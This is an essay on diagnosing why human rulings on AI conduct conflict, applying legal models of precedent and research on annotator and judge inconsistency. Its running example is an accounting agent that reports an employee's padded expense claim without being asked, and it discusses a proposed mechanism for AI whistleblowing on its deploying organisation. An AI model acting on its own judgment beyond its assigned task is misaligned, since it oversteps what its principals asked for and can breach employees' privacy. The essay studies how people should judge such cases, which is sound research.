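# Telling error, context difference and value disagreement apart in conflicting human rulings

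## What are the three possible explanations, and what does each call for?

People judge the conduct of AI systems in many settings. Annotators rate a model's answers for pay, users complain about an assistant, and auditors read the logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A person's verdict on one such case is a *ruling*, and the person who gives it is a *judge*. Developers can use past rulings to guide a system's later conduct, much as courts use precedents. But rulings conflict for different reasons, and a system that learns from them must distinguish the reasons. One judge may have made a mistake, the cases may differ in a way that nobody recorded, or the judges may care about different things. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the verdicts alone can look identical under all three.

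Suppose an AI agent reconciling a firm's accounts checks expense claims against receipts and finds that an employee claimed $420 for a hotel stay that cost $240. Nobody asked it to look for misconduct. It sends the employee's manager a short message with both figures and goes back to work. A judge reads the log and approves of the agent's conduct. At another firm, an agent finds a similar padded claim and sends a similar message, but a different judge condemns its conduct. Roughly, the two rulings conflict if no single standard could support both on the recorded facts.

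### Error, context difference and value disagreement

Suppose the condemning judge misread the log. The agent wrote only to the manager, but the judge mistook the address for a mailing list that reaches the whole department and condemned a public shaming that never happened. The judge would withdraw the ruling on seeing the correct address. This makes the ruling an *error*, meaning one that its author would withdraw, by their own standards, after seeing the facts and reasons correctly. An error calls for *correction*, which means withdrawing or overriding the ruling. Errors can come from overlooking a reason the judge accepts as well as from misreading a fact. Being outvoted does not make a ruling an error, because the majority's disagreement is not direct evidence of what the judge would say on a second look.

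Now suppose both judges read their logs correctly, but only the first firm had a written policy that requires anyone who handles its accounts to report irregularities. The logs do not include company policies, so the cases look alike. This is a *context difference*, meaning that a morally relevant fact missing from the record separates the cases and explains the opposite rulings. The response is *distinction*, which keeps both rulings and adds that fact to the record. The agent then has better guidance than either ruling gave alone, because it knows to look for a duty to report.

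Facts of this kind can matter a great deal. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sketches a formal mechanism for an AI to report on the organisation that built or deployed it. A report that breaches secrecy can count as protected whistleblowing if it goes through an authorised channel, normally internal compliance first, but it is an unauthorised disclosure if it goes through a channel that the policy does not authorise. The scheme covers only wrongdoing by the organisation itself, so it would not apply to a padded expense claim, but a transcript that omits the status of the channel would be just as misleading in either case.

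Finally, suppose both firms have the same policy, and both judges know it and have read the logs carefully. The approving judge puts honesty about the firm's money first, while the condemning judge gives more weight to loyalty among coworkers and to the privacy of an employee's records. This is a *value disagreement*, a conflict that remains when the judges share the facts and reason competently, because they weigh considerations differently. The response is *tolerance*, which means accepting both rulings as permissible.

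Reporting wrongdoing invites such disagreement because, as Slavkovik and colleagues put it, it is both rule-breaking and desirable. It breaches a duty of privacy or secrecy for the sake of a public good. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears a plan for a terrorist attack and a smart house that calls the police over marijuana smoke from a teenager's room. The two households have much the same claim to privacy, but the danger to others differs. People who agree on every fact about both homes can still disagree about how serious the danger must be to justify a report.

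Researchers have made similar distinctions in data annotation, the labelling of text or images by people. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates true annotation errors from *human label variation*, in which annotators give different but valid labels to the same item. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, drew on 132 publications and ten interviews to identify five sources of problems: error, ambiguous instructions, "impossibility" (the item lacks the information needed to label it), subjectivity, and annotators from outside the population whose views the project wants. Impossibility comes closest to a context difference. They define error as a failure to follow instructions, but an annotator can follow bad instructions perfectly or depart from them for a good reason. They also suggest clearer instructions as a remedy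 for subjectivity. That makes sense for a team measuring one well-defined concept, but it would not help with the two judges of the expense report, who disagree about what matters and would still disagree if the question were reworded.

### Why the question arises for AI

The written principles that companies publish for their AI systems leave gaps. The constitution that Anthropic issued for its Claude models in January 2026 discusses a case similar to the running example, in which Claude discovers during a task that the business using it is orchestrating a massive fraud, and its explicit guidelines don't cover the situation. The document says that Claude may not know what legitimate reasons could explain the activity, who else is already aware of it, or what oversight is under way, and it favours raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action. People could cite this passage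 to defend the expense-claim agent, which only raised a concern, or to criticise it for doing so unasked and without knowing the background.

One proposal for filling such gaps is to collect human rulings on particular cases. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. The researchers gathered 33 questions that people might ask an AI about legal problems, many from a Reddit forum, and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts identified the "key dimensions" that determined what sort of answer was appropriate. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, these included where the company operated and whether minors played its games. A language model then rewrote the questions with those details changed, and the researchers planned to have members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful various answers would be. An AI system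 could then use the rated cases as precedents when answering a new question. Feng and colleagues noted that a case missing key details may make a weak precedent.

The idea has since become more mainstream. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) gave it a basis in legal theory, arguing that general rules get their meaning from the interpretations that build up as people apply them to concrete disputes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists repositories of past decisions among the methods inspired by legal reasoning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's rulebook for its models, compares the problem to that of a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs explicit rulings to settle the messy ones. The rulebook includes worked examples, often on hard requests near a decision boundary. Anthropic says it may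 publish hard cases alongside some of its guidelines.

Experimental evidence also suggests that past rulings carry information that rules lack. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, asked members of three Reddit communities and two demographic groups to moderate comments or rate posts for toxicity. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw similar past cases and reached a decision by marking each as a precedent or as not applicable. In four of the five groups, precedents brought decisions closer to the group's known judgments, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and by 21 to 33 points for language models that followed the same procedure. The improvement was statistically significant only when the chosen precedents were binding. But the method treats every stored ruling as reliable, so mistaken rulings also bind later decisions.

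Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, also points out that a repository can't find the differences that matter between cases unless its experts thought to list them. Any two cases have endless similarities and differences, a point he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If no expert mentions a written duty to report, the two expense claims enter the collection as one case with opposite outcomes. Caputo would open the choice of dimensions for comparing cases to public deliberation.

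He also values cases because they let people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. This helps when a collection has to draw on people with very different outlooks, but a verdict without a reason is little help in telling the three explanations apart. If the condemning judge had added "the whole department saw it", anyone with the log could have spotted the misreading.

### What the wrong response costs

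A *case base* is a stored collection of precedents. Each of the three responses changes it differently, so a wrong diagnosis affects later conduct. The table compares the true explanation of a conflict with the response someone chooses.

| True explanation | Correction | Distinction | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Fits | A false exception enters the rules | A mistake survives as diversity |
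| Context difference | A sound ruling disappears | Fits | A duty looks optional |
| Value disagreement | A legitimate view disappears | A false exception enters the rules | Fits |

Majority voting can unintentionally erase a legitimate view because it treats the losing label as an error. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of some 20,000 online posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and on 405 of those they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Workers who disagreed in this way often highlighted much the same words as evidence, which suggests that they read the post the same way but set different thresholds. When a model trained on the majority labels was wrong about these posts, its average confidence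 was 0.71. A model that learned each worker's labels separately was wrong more often, but its confidence when wrong was about 0.50. Discarding the minority label had removed a sign that the post was contestable. It is less clear how many of the discarded labels were legitimate views, since, as Muhumuza and colleagues concede, a two-to-one split could also mean that one worker misread the post.

This can harm the judges too. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of annotation managers who often treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay them. Where the instructions were ambiguous or the items lacked information, this could not have solved the problem, because new annotators would have faced the same instructions and items.

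False exceptions are harder to notice because producing them feels like careful analysis. In the case of the judge who misread the address, a curator who assumes that both rulings are right will look for a fact that separates the cases, and will always find one. Perhaps the first employee padded a hotel bill and the second a taxi fare, or the second message was sent on a Friday. From the first of these differences, the agent would learn to report padded hotel bills but not padded taxi fares. Chen and Zhang's procedure allows this mistake because participants can mark a past case as a precedent or as not applicable, but not as wrongly decided. A participant who thinks a past ruling is wrong can avoid following it only by treating the new case as different.

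Tolerance can also be the wrong response. If the condemnation based on a misread address stays in the case base as a respectable minority opinion, later agents will think it is morally contested whether one may send a discreet message to a manager, even though the judge objected only to a public announcement and nobody holds the view on record. If the rulings conflict because their contexts differ, an agent that tolerates both will think it may report or stay silent as it likes. But silence breaches a duty at the firm with the written policy, and the judge may have been right to condemn a report at the other firm.

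How much caution each of these failures deserves depends on the stakes and on how likely each explanation is.

### Mixed conflicts and mistaken values

A single conflict can have several explanations at once. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxicity in online comments, annotators sorted their own disagreements into errors, subjective differences and "orthogonal" answers, which were different but both correct. They had initially agreed exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% for every question, and most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Some subjective disagreements, however, also involved an error or an orthogonal answer.

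The expense report could easily be such a mixture. The judge who condemned it may have misread the address and also care a great deal about privacy, and the firm may have no policy on reporting. Correcting the address alone might not change the ruling, in which case it was not an error by the definition above, even though it rested partly on a false belief. An investigator who stopped there might attribute the remaining disagreement to values and never ask about the policy. Value disagreement is diagnosed by elimination, so the diagnosis is only as reliable as the earlier search for mistakes and missing facts.

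Judges can also be mistaken about values. Some of these mistakes fit the definition of error. For example, a judge who condemned the report out of loyalty may think about who ends up paying for padded claims and realise that loyalty never mattered that much to them. A harder case is a judge who knows all the facts, reasons well, and still holds that a colleague's theft is nobody else's business. If some values are better than others, which philosophers dispute, this judge may be wrong even though no appeal to their own standards will reveal it.

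Anthropic leaves room for that possibility when it asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, more like unresolved problems in mathematics than settled answers. OpenAI writes that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Read strictly, this means only that people can't all agree on one answer, so one side could still be wrong. Someone can accept both rulings on the expense report as permissible without believing that both judges are right about what matters. It may be enough that neither judge can show the other a mistake.

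## When do two rulings really conflict?

Two rulings can reach opposite outcomes in similar cases without conflicting. A judge applying a single standard can approve of reporting one false expense claim and condemn reporting another, if something in the second case outweighs the reason that justified the first report. Legal theorists have developed a fairly exact way to tell whether a single standard could support both rulings.

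Court judges need a way to tell when two rulings conflict because they have to follow precedents that never match the case before them in every detail. Lamond (2005), in *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, argued that a precedent is a decision about how the reasons balanced in one case, which later courts must treat as correct, rather than a rule like one laid down by statute. The philosopher John Horty formalized this idea as the *reason model* of precedent, and Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, connected it to earlier research on AI and law.

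### Rulings as rankings of reasons

The reason model describes a case by its *factors*, which are facts that count for or against one outcome. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same outcome. A ruling consists of the factors present in the case, the outcome, and the judge's reason, whose factors must be present in the case and favour that outcome.

Suppose the accounting agent reports a false claim for $40,000, and again nobody asked it to look for misconduct. The large sum is a reason to approve of the agent's report, and the lack of a request is a reason to condemn it. In ruling 1, the judge approves because the sum is large. This implies a ranking in which a large sum outweighs the lack of a request.

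At another firm, an agent reports a false claim of the same size, again without being asked, but its evidence comes from a private message between two employees. The private message is a third factor, which counts toward condemning the report. The judge condemns this report (ruling 2). Whether ruling 2 conflicts with ruling 1 depends on the judge's reason.

| Reason given for ruling 2 | Ranking it implies | Conflict with ruling 1? |
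|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | No request outweighs a large sum | Yes |
| Private message | A private message outweighs a large sum | No |
| Both together | The two together outweigh a large sum | No |

If the judge justifies ruling 2 by saying that nobody asked, the two rulings rank the same two reasons in opposite order. If the judge cites the private message instead, both rulings fit one standard, which ranks the private message first, the large sum second and the lack of a request last. Ruling 2 then *distinguishes* ruling 1, meaning that it reaches the opposite outcome by relying on a factor absent from the earlier case.

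In the general definition, a ruling is a triple ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the set of factors present, R is the judge's reason and s is the outcome. It implies that a reason V for s outranks a reason U for the opposite outcome whenever V contains every factor in R and X contains every factor in U. Adding factors that favor the same outcome never weakens the winning reason, and the winning reason outranks any combination of the opposing factors that were present. A case base is *inconsistent* if two of its rulings rank the same pair of reasons in opposite ways.

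*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) extends an earlier shortcut for checking this. Two rulings with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when each judge's reason was also present in the other judge's case. The large sum and the lack of a request were present in both of the cases above, but the private message was present only in the second. With the shortcut, a hundred approvals and a hundred condemnations need only 10,000 checks, instead of the more than a million pairs of opposing reasons there are to compare with ten factors on each side.

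Rulings can conflict even when their cases differ in ways that matter. Suppose the first firm also had a written policy requiring the report, but the judge approved only because the sum was large, and the second judge condemned only because nobody asked. These rulings conflict, although each judge could have cited another factor and a different choice of reasons would have made the rulings consistent. Canavotto's simplest example of an inconsistent case base has this structure.

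Conversely, rulings that look erratic can be consistent. One judge approves of reporting a large fraud although nobody asked for a report. Another approves of reporting a large fraud on the evidence of a private message, where the agent had been asked to report. A third condemns a report because it relied on a private message and nobody had asked for it. These rulings don't conflict, since objections that are too weak separately may be strong enough together. Horty and Bench-Capon disagree with Lamond on this point. Lamond describes a precedent's effect partly as a growing list of facts that failed to defeat its reason. They argue that a list of single facts can't show whether two of them together would defeat it.

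The test compares rulings two at a time, so it can miss rankings that run in a circle. Suppose four rulings imply that a large sum outweighs the lack of a request, the lack of a request outweighs an employee's earlier warning for fraud, the earlier warning outweighs a private message, and the private message outweighs a large sum. No two reverse each other, so the case base is consistent by the definition, but no single scale of importance could contain all four. A curator who wants such a scale needs a stricter test. Horty and Bench-Capon mention stronger rankings that allow inferences along a chain, including one that limits these inferences to factors that promote the same value.

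### What an inconsistency means outside court

In law, a later court that creates an inconsistency has normally breached a duty. Horty (2015), in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, each in response to its own case. This works because every court must respect the parts of the ranking that earlier courts have settled.

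People who judge the conduct of AI systems usually have no such duty. The second judge may never have seen ruling 1 and may have no reason to defer to it. An inconsistency between the two rulings is therefore not evidence that the later one is wrong. It could come from an error, a fact missing from the record or a difference in values.

Consistent rulings don't prove that the judges agree, either. The judge in ruling 1 never had to consider a private message. If shown the second case, that judge might have approved of the report anyway. The two judges would then have a value disagreement that doesn't appear in the case base, because nobody has put the second case to both of them.

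### Conflicts without stated reasons

Many rulings come without a reason, especially when annotators only tick a box. The *result model* can still be applied to these because it uses only the outcome and all the factors, not the judge's explanation. Under this model, a ruling requires the same outcome in a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome, meaning that every factor that favoured the outcome is still present and there is no new factor against it. Lawyers call this arguing *a fortiori*, from a weaker case to a stronger one.

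*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example from trade secret disputes. In two cases, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product was open to reverse engineering. In the first, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, but won. In the second, the plaintiff had not disclosed the secret and the defendant had obtained it by deceit, but the plaintiff lost. The second plaintiff had the stronger case on both points of difference, so no stated reason could reconcile the rulings on the recorded factors. If a new case has all four factors, the first ruling requires a win for the plaintiff and the second a win for the defendant. The paper is about checking whether software that predicts court decisions respects precedent, which is hard to define when precedents conflict.

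Under the result model, rulings 1 and 2 don't conflict, whatever the second judge said. The private message makes approval harder to justify in the second case, so ruling 1 doesn't control it. That is correct if the private message was the second judge's reason, but wrong if the judge would have condemned any report that nobody asked for.

The two rulings would conflict if the second firm had a written duty to report and there had been no private message. The case for approval would then have been stronger than in the first case, and no available reason could reconcile condemning the report with ruling 1. Rulings also conflict when the recorded factors are identical and the outcomes are opposite, so opposite verdicts like those on the two padded hotel claims need an explanation even before anyone knows what the judges were thinking.

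Every conflict under the result model is also a conflict under the reason model, but not the other way round. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, reports a suggestion of Horty's that explains why: the result model treats each judge as having relied on every factor that favoured the outcome. This is the most cautious way to read a bare verdict, because a reason with more factors applies to fewer later cases. For a dataset of verdicts alone, the result model therefore gives a minimum number of conflicts. Counting every pair of similar cases with opposite outcomes would usually give too many, and only the judges' reasons can narrow the range between the two counts.

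### Can a judge always find a difference?

In a speech on precedent, Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, asks what following a past decision involves in the common law if the facts are never the same. The worry for the reason model is that distinguishing cases might be too easy. A judge who disliked ruling 1 could point to some new detail and condemn the next agent without contradicting any earlier ruling.

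Most differences between two cases don't affect whether their rulings conflict. *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken, 2021) counts a difference as relevant only if it makes the new case weaker for the earlier outcome. In its example, a plaintiff won a trade-secret case in which the defendant had used deceit, the plaintiff had taken security measures but disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the information was obtainable elsewhere. In the new case, the plaintiff again took security measures and disclosed the secret, but the defendant bribed an employee instead of using deceit, the product can be reverse-engineered, and the record doesn't show that the information was obtainable elsewhere.

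These cases differ in four ways, but only two of the differences could justify deciding against the new plaintiff. The new case lacks the deceit and adds the possibility of reverse engineering, and both differences weaken the plaintiff's position. The bribery and the missing point about other sources strengthen it, so they cannot justify departing from the precedent. If the first court had relied on deceit alone, a lack of security measures in a new case would not be a relevant difference either, because the measures were not part of the court's reason. Prakken proves that, in a consistent case base, an outcome is compulsory exactly when some precedent for it has no relevant differences from the new case.

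Distinguishing a case also constrains later decisions, because it adds to the ranking of reasons. A judge who condemns an agent because it used a private message has ranked that factor above a large sum, and must keep to that ranking in later cases, even when the agent behaved more sympathetically. Distinctions that a judge invents to reach a preferred outcome are binding in the same way.

Theorists who think precedents create strict rules have raised several objections to reasoning by analogy. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, replies that these objections apply at best equally well to their own theories, which also fail to explain why courts distinguish cases at all. That is a fair answer to a rival theory of precedent, but distinguishing remains easy. If the list of factors counts a spelling mistake against a report, a judge can rank that mistake above a $40,000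 fraud without contradiction, as long as no earlier ruling has settled the matter. The formal constraints on distinguishing are weak, as Mullins concedes, and legal systems seem to rely on informal ones as well. We can use the model to check whether a proposed difference would reconcile two rulings, but finding out whether the difference mattered takes other evidence, such as the judge's response to a case without it.

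### Who decides what counts as a factor?

The model takes the factors and their directions as given, but in practice somebody has to extract them. According to Horty and Bench-Capon, court judges rarely if ever refer explicitly to factors in this sense, and rarely state the rule behind a decision. Researchers working on trade-secret law could use legal treatises as a good guide to the considerations that mattered. No treatise on the conduct of AI agents has comparable standing.

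The choice of list can create or remove a conflict. If the list left out "private message", as it left out the duty to report, ruling 2 would look identical to ruling 1 except for its opposite outcome, and the two would conflict under both models. Anyone who compared the judge's stated reason with the list could notice the omission.

A list of factors that is too fine, by contrast, can hide real conflicts. If it has separate factors for private messages sent by email, by text and through the firm's chat system, a ruling about one need not apply to the others. Some of these divisions might matter, but others would make conflicting rulings look like rulings on different kinds of case. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the number of factors depends on the analyst, which is why the model never decides a case by counting them. They also cite work showing that a theory can rarely explain every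 decision in a large case base, and suggest that subjective coding of factors may be part of the reason. So a recorded inconsistency may come from a coder's mistake rather than an error in either ruling.

Directions also cause problems because two facts together can have an effect that neither would suggest alone. Horty and Bench-Capon discuss Prakken's jogging example, in which heat and rain together affect the decision differently than either does by itself. They solve this by treating "hot and wet" as a third factor, which works only if the analyst already knows about the interaction.

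Some features are also matters of degree. A false claim for $40,000 is a strong reason to report, but it is hard to say whether an excess of $180 counts for or against reporting. Prakken observes that analysts often face this difficulty, and he proposes a version of the model in which they need only say which direction of change favours which outcome. A larger sum strengthens the case for reporting, so a judge who approved of reporting $180 should not condemn a report of $40,000 when everything else is equal. This version is less expressive, but Prakken thinks it is easier to apply.

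The absence of a factor that favors one side doesn't always favor the other. In Mullins's example, a defendant who bribed the plaintiff's employee strengthens the plaintiff's case, but a defendant who bribed nobody gets no credit for it. A record that doesn't mention a fact may also be incomplete. Inferring that an unrecorded fact is false requires what logicians call the closed-world assumption, and Horty suggests deciding factor by factor whether to make it.

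If an agent log leaves out company policies, that is poor evidence that the firm has none on reporting. The absence of a request to look for fraud is much better evidence that nobody made one, at least if the log includes all the agent's instructions. Treating both omissions alike would lead a reader either to assume a difference between the cases that doesn't exist or to miss a real one.

### What if someone rewrites the reason?

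Later readers may modify a judge's reason even when it is clearly stated. Mullins illustrates this with imaginary cases about animals on aeroplanes. In the first, a court allows an airline to refuse a passenger's crocodile because it is a safety or hygiene risk, even though it is in a cage or on a leash. In the second, the animal is a leashed dog that also poses such a risk, but the passenger wins because it is their assistance animal. The second case distinguishes the first in the same way as the private message distinguishes ruling 1.

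The next case involves an assistance dog without a leash. The reason in the second case covers it, so the passenger should win. But a court that wants to avoid this result can say that the earlier decision depended on the dog being both an assistance animal and on a leash. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. The court replaces a clear reason with a longer one, adding a fact that was present in the earlier case but that nobody had relied on. Real courts do this too. The House of Lords did it to avoid an old doctrine that shielded employers from liability when one employee injured another. It read the precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

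A curator could do the same to ruling 2. Suppose the judge's only stated reason was that nobody asked for the report, so that the ruling conflicts with ruling 1. If the curator rewrites the reason as "nobody asked, and the evidence came from a private message", the conflict disappears, although neither judge has changed their mind. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit to every precedent, the reason model collapses into the result model. Courts can expand each reason until it includes every factor that favoured the outcome, and the judges' own explanations then constrain nobody. The only conflicts left would be those that no choice of reasons could remove.

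This is a serious objection if the case for the reason model depends on accepting reasons as stated. Horty answers that such rewriting is a disguised form of overruling. Distinguishing adds a ranking without changing the existing ones, whereas reinterpretation removes one. After the curator's edit, the case base no longer implies what the judge said, that the lack of a request outweighs a large sum.

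Mullins largely agrees, but calls the practice constrained overruling because some of the precedent survives. The outcome stays the same, and the new reason can use only facts that were present in the original case. Ruling 2 still supports the weaker ranking that a private message and the lack of a request together outweigh a large sum. Because the practice still takes away some of the earlier court's authority, he suggests there are good reasons to reserve it for courts that also have the power to overrule.

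Other rulings can make a reason harder to rewrite. Suppose a second judge also condemned an agent's report of a large fraud because nobody asked for it, but in that case the agent wrote to people outside the firm and used no private message. The curator can't add "private message" to both reasons, because the second case didn't involve one. The curator would have to give each ruling a different hidden reason, although both judges gave the same one. Mullins thinks this would be formally permissible but would look opportunistic. He doesn't forbid it, because a strict ban would let a precedent control cases beyond its own facts.

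Some reinterpretation may also be justified. Mullins reports Lamond's view that the substance of a decision is binding, not its wording, and that later courts usually have to construct the reason from the decision. People rating an AI's conduct choose their words less carefully than courts do. A judge who types "it wasn't asked to" may have assumed, without saying so, that the AI needed to be asked because a private message was involved. The longer reason would then be the accurate one, and the apparent conflict would come from a hasty comment.

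But a curator who rewrites the comment without checking is making a convenient guess that removes the conflict. Unlike a court reading a century-old precedent, the curator can often ask the judge whether the same report would have been acceptable if the evidence had come from receipts. If the judge would still condemn it because nobody asked, the conflict with ruling 1 is real.

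## What can the pattern of many judges' rulings show?

A curator with only two conflicting rulings can compare the reasons and question the judges. With thousands of rulings by dozens of judges, the curator can also look for patterns, because habitual mistakes and settled values both affect rulings across many cases. One judge may approve far more often than the rest, or the same few judges may keep dissenting together. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely what such patterns can establish, both for courts and for the annotators whose judgments train AI systems.

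### Ruling out differences between caseloads

Suppose a company has several thousand logs in which accounting agents reported false expense claims, and it gives each log to one judge. Judge A approves of the decision to report in 70% of cases and judge B in 40%. If the company sent B all the logs from one client, the gap may exist because that client's agents behaved worse. But if the company assigns the logs at random, A and B receive the same mix of cases, apart from chance, even in facts missing from the record, such as whether a firm has a written duty to report. A 30-point gap over many cases must then come from the judges, who make different mistakes or apply different standards.

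Many courts assign cases to judges at random. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) worked out what judges' approval rates imply under random assignment. His method needs very little information about the cases, which don't have to resemble each other or have known right answers. The one strict condition is that the choice of judge must not affect whether a case enters or stays in the data.

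That condition is easy to break by accident. In US immigration courts, applicants more often abandon or withdraw an asylum claim when their judge rarely grants asylum. Many studies drop those claims, but Fischman counted them as negative decisions because dropping them would make strict judges look more lenient than they are. An annotation project that lets people skip difficult logs has the same problem. The problem is worse with user complaints, because users choose both the system they use and the incidents they complain about.

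Random assignment also helps only when comparing totals. It shows that the gap between A and B doesn't come from their caseloads, but a particular approval by A may still differ from a particular condemnation by B because only the firm in A's case had a reporting policy.

### How often do the judges disagree?

Approval rates alone don't show how much judges disagree. Two judges who each approve half of all cases may approve the same half, opposite halves, or cases at random. Since only one of them ruled on each case, the records don't show how the other would have ruled.

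Fischman gives a range for how often two judges would disagree. If they would approve shares p and q of the same cases, they disagree on at least |p − q| of them and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. The minimum occurs when the lenient judge approves everything the strict judge approves, and the maximum occurs when their approvals overlap as little as possible. Judges A and B, with approval rates of 70% and 40%, must disagree on at least 30% of the logs and could disagree on as many as 90%.

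Fischman checked the range on two US Supreme Court justices, who voted on the same cases and so can be compared directly. In the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Given only these rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. Ginsburg took the liberal side against Thomas in 37% of cases, and Thomas took it against Ginsburg in 4%. A simple difference in how liberal the two justices were cannot explain that 4%.

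Recording a few facts about each case can narrow the range of possible disagreement. Suppose judges C and D each approve half of all reports, so the minimum disagreement is zero. Half the reports rest on receipts and half on private messages. If C approves 80% of the reports based on receipts and 20% of those based on private messages, while D does the reverse, they must disagree on at least 60% of each kind, and therefore at least 60% overall. Splitting the cases this way never widens the range, but sometimes leaves it unchanged. It can also show what divides the judges, in this case the private messages. It doesn't show whether D values privacy less than C or has misunderstood how the agents got the messages.

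A more direct method is to have two judges rule on the same case. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found a natural version of this at the Federal Court of Canada, where people denied refugee status can ask for a review. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case, and if so, another judge holds a full hearing. Norris compared judges who let through the same share of claimants at the first stage. If claimants approved by one of these judges win more often at the full hearing, that judge is probably better at picking out strong cases.

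Judges with equal approval rates would disagree on an estimated 13.2% of all cases. Because approvals are rare at this stage, that disagreement affects 57.6% of the claimants such a judge approves. An estimate based on approval rates alone would have put the minimum disagreement between these judges at zero.

Norris also found clues about the cause of the inconsistency. Judges became much more consistent in their first year, and those with less than five years' experience were less consistent when their workload was high. Mistakes are a more natural explanation for this pattern than values, since a busy month doesn't usually change what a judge cares about. Norris regards the evidence for mistakes over differing judicial philosophies as only suggestive. His caution is justified because his model places every claim on a single scale from weak to strong, so a judge who ranked claims by a different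 but defensible standard would look inconsistent, just as a careless judge would.

### Dividing the disagreement between error and indeterminacy

A developer would like to know how much of the disagreement should be corrected and how much tolerated. Fischman's method gives a partial answer with two quantities. *Indeterminacy* is the share of cases for which the governing standard doesn't require a single outcome, and *error* is the share of decisions that conflict with what the standard does require. Fischman's sense of error is broader than the one used so far, because it includes the ruling of a judge who knowingly puts personal conviction above the law, even though the judge's own standards might never lead them to withdraw it.

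An observer cannot measure either judicial error or legal indeterminacy alone without making assumptions about what the law requires. But if judges with comparable caseloads approve at different rates, then either some of them are wrong or some cases could properly go either way, so an observer who accepts less indeterminacy must accept more error.

Fischman illustrates this with an imaginary court of seven judges who share the work equally and approve 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. If every case has one right answer and 30% of cases deserve approval, the judge who approves 60% must be wrong in at least 30% of cases, and the judge who approves 10% in at least 20%. The minimum error rate, averaged over all seven judges, is 12.9%. Assuming that any other share of cases deserves approval gives an average at least as high, because 30% is the middle judge's rate.

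If a fifth of the cases are indeterminate and another fifth require approval, a judge can approve anything from 20% to 40% of cases without making a mistake. Four of the judges fall within that range. The other three must be wrong in at least 10%, 10% and 20% of cases, which lowers the court's minimum average error rate to 5.7%. The approval rates of the most lenient and the strictest judge are 50 percentage points apart, so every judge can be free of error only if at least half of the cases are indeterminate.

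Plotting the minimum error for every level of indeterminacy gives what Fischman calls an *indeterminacy-error curve*. Combinations below the curve are impossible, and the approval rates give no reason to prefer any of the remaining combinations to another. A follower of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that the law always has a right answer, would assume zero indeterminacy and use the curve to find the minimum error. A sceptic who thinks law is whatever courts decide would assume zero error and use it to find the minimum indeterminacy. They can accept the same curve and still disagree about where on it the court lies.

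Fischman applied the method to asylum decisions in a draft paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. He used 2,593 claims that Chinese applicants brought before the New York immigration court in 2003. He excluded claims raised as a defence against deportation because the court may not have assigned them to judges at random. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, the rates of granting asylum were spread fairly evenly from 2% to 89%. Two judges picked at random would have disagreed on somewhere between 27% and 52% of claims.

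| Assumption | Imaginary court | New York asylum claims |
|---|---|---|
| Every case has one right answer | At least 12.9% of decisions wrong | At least 20% wrong |
| A fifth of cases are indeterminate | At least 5.7% wrong | At least 10% wrong |
| No judge is ever wrong | At least 50% of cases indeterminate | At least 84% indeterminate |

The draft includes a warning that its method for estimating chance variation had a problem, though Fischman expected the correction to change little. A larger set of cases supports the basic finding. TRAC, a research centre that tracks US government records, reports in *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* that the New York judges' denial rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 7.3% to 92.8% over 24,164 cases.

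If asylum law is mostly clear, these numbers imply that a great many decisions were wrong, but if the judges were mostly right, the law settled very little. Some of the gap probably comes from disagreement about facts. Fischman points out that some judges may find applicants' accounts of persecution credible far more often than others do, and a judge who disbelieves a truthful witness has made a factual mistake. His figures for error and indeterminacy include these credibility judgments as well as questions of law.

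The choice of assumption also affects the remedy. Better training and closer review should reduce error. But Fischman observes that if a case is truly indeterminate, it is less obvious why a better-trained judge or an appeal court should be the one to exercise the discretion. Similarly, a company that finds a large gap between its annotators could retrain them all to the same standard, but if the gap comes from indeterminate cases, retraining would only replace several permissible standards with the company's own.

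### Agreement is not accuracy

Companies often judge annotators by how well they agree with their colleagues, and an example from Fischman shows how this can go wrong. Two judges on a court decide every case wrongly in exactly the same way. When a third judge joins who is always right, the court makes fewer errors but its judges disagree more. Anyone who measured quality by agreement would want to dismiss the new judge.

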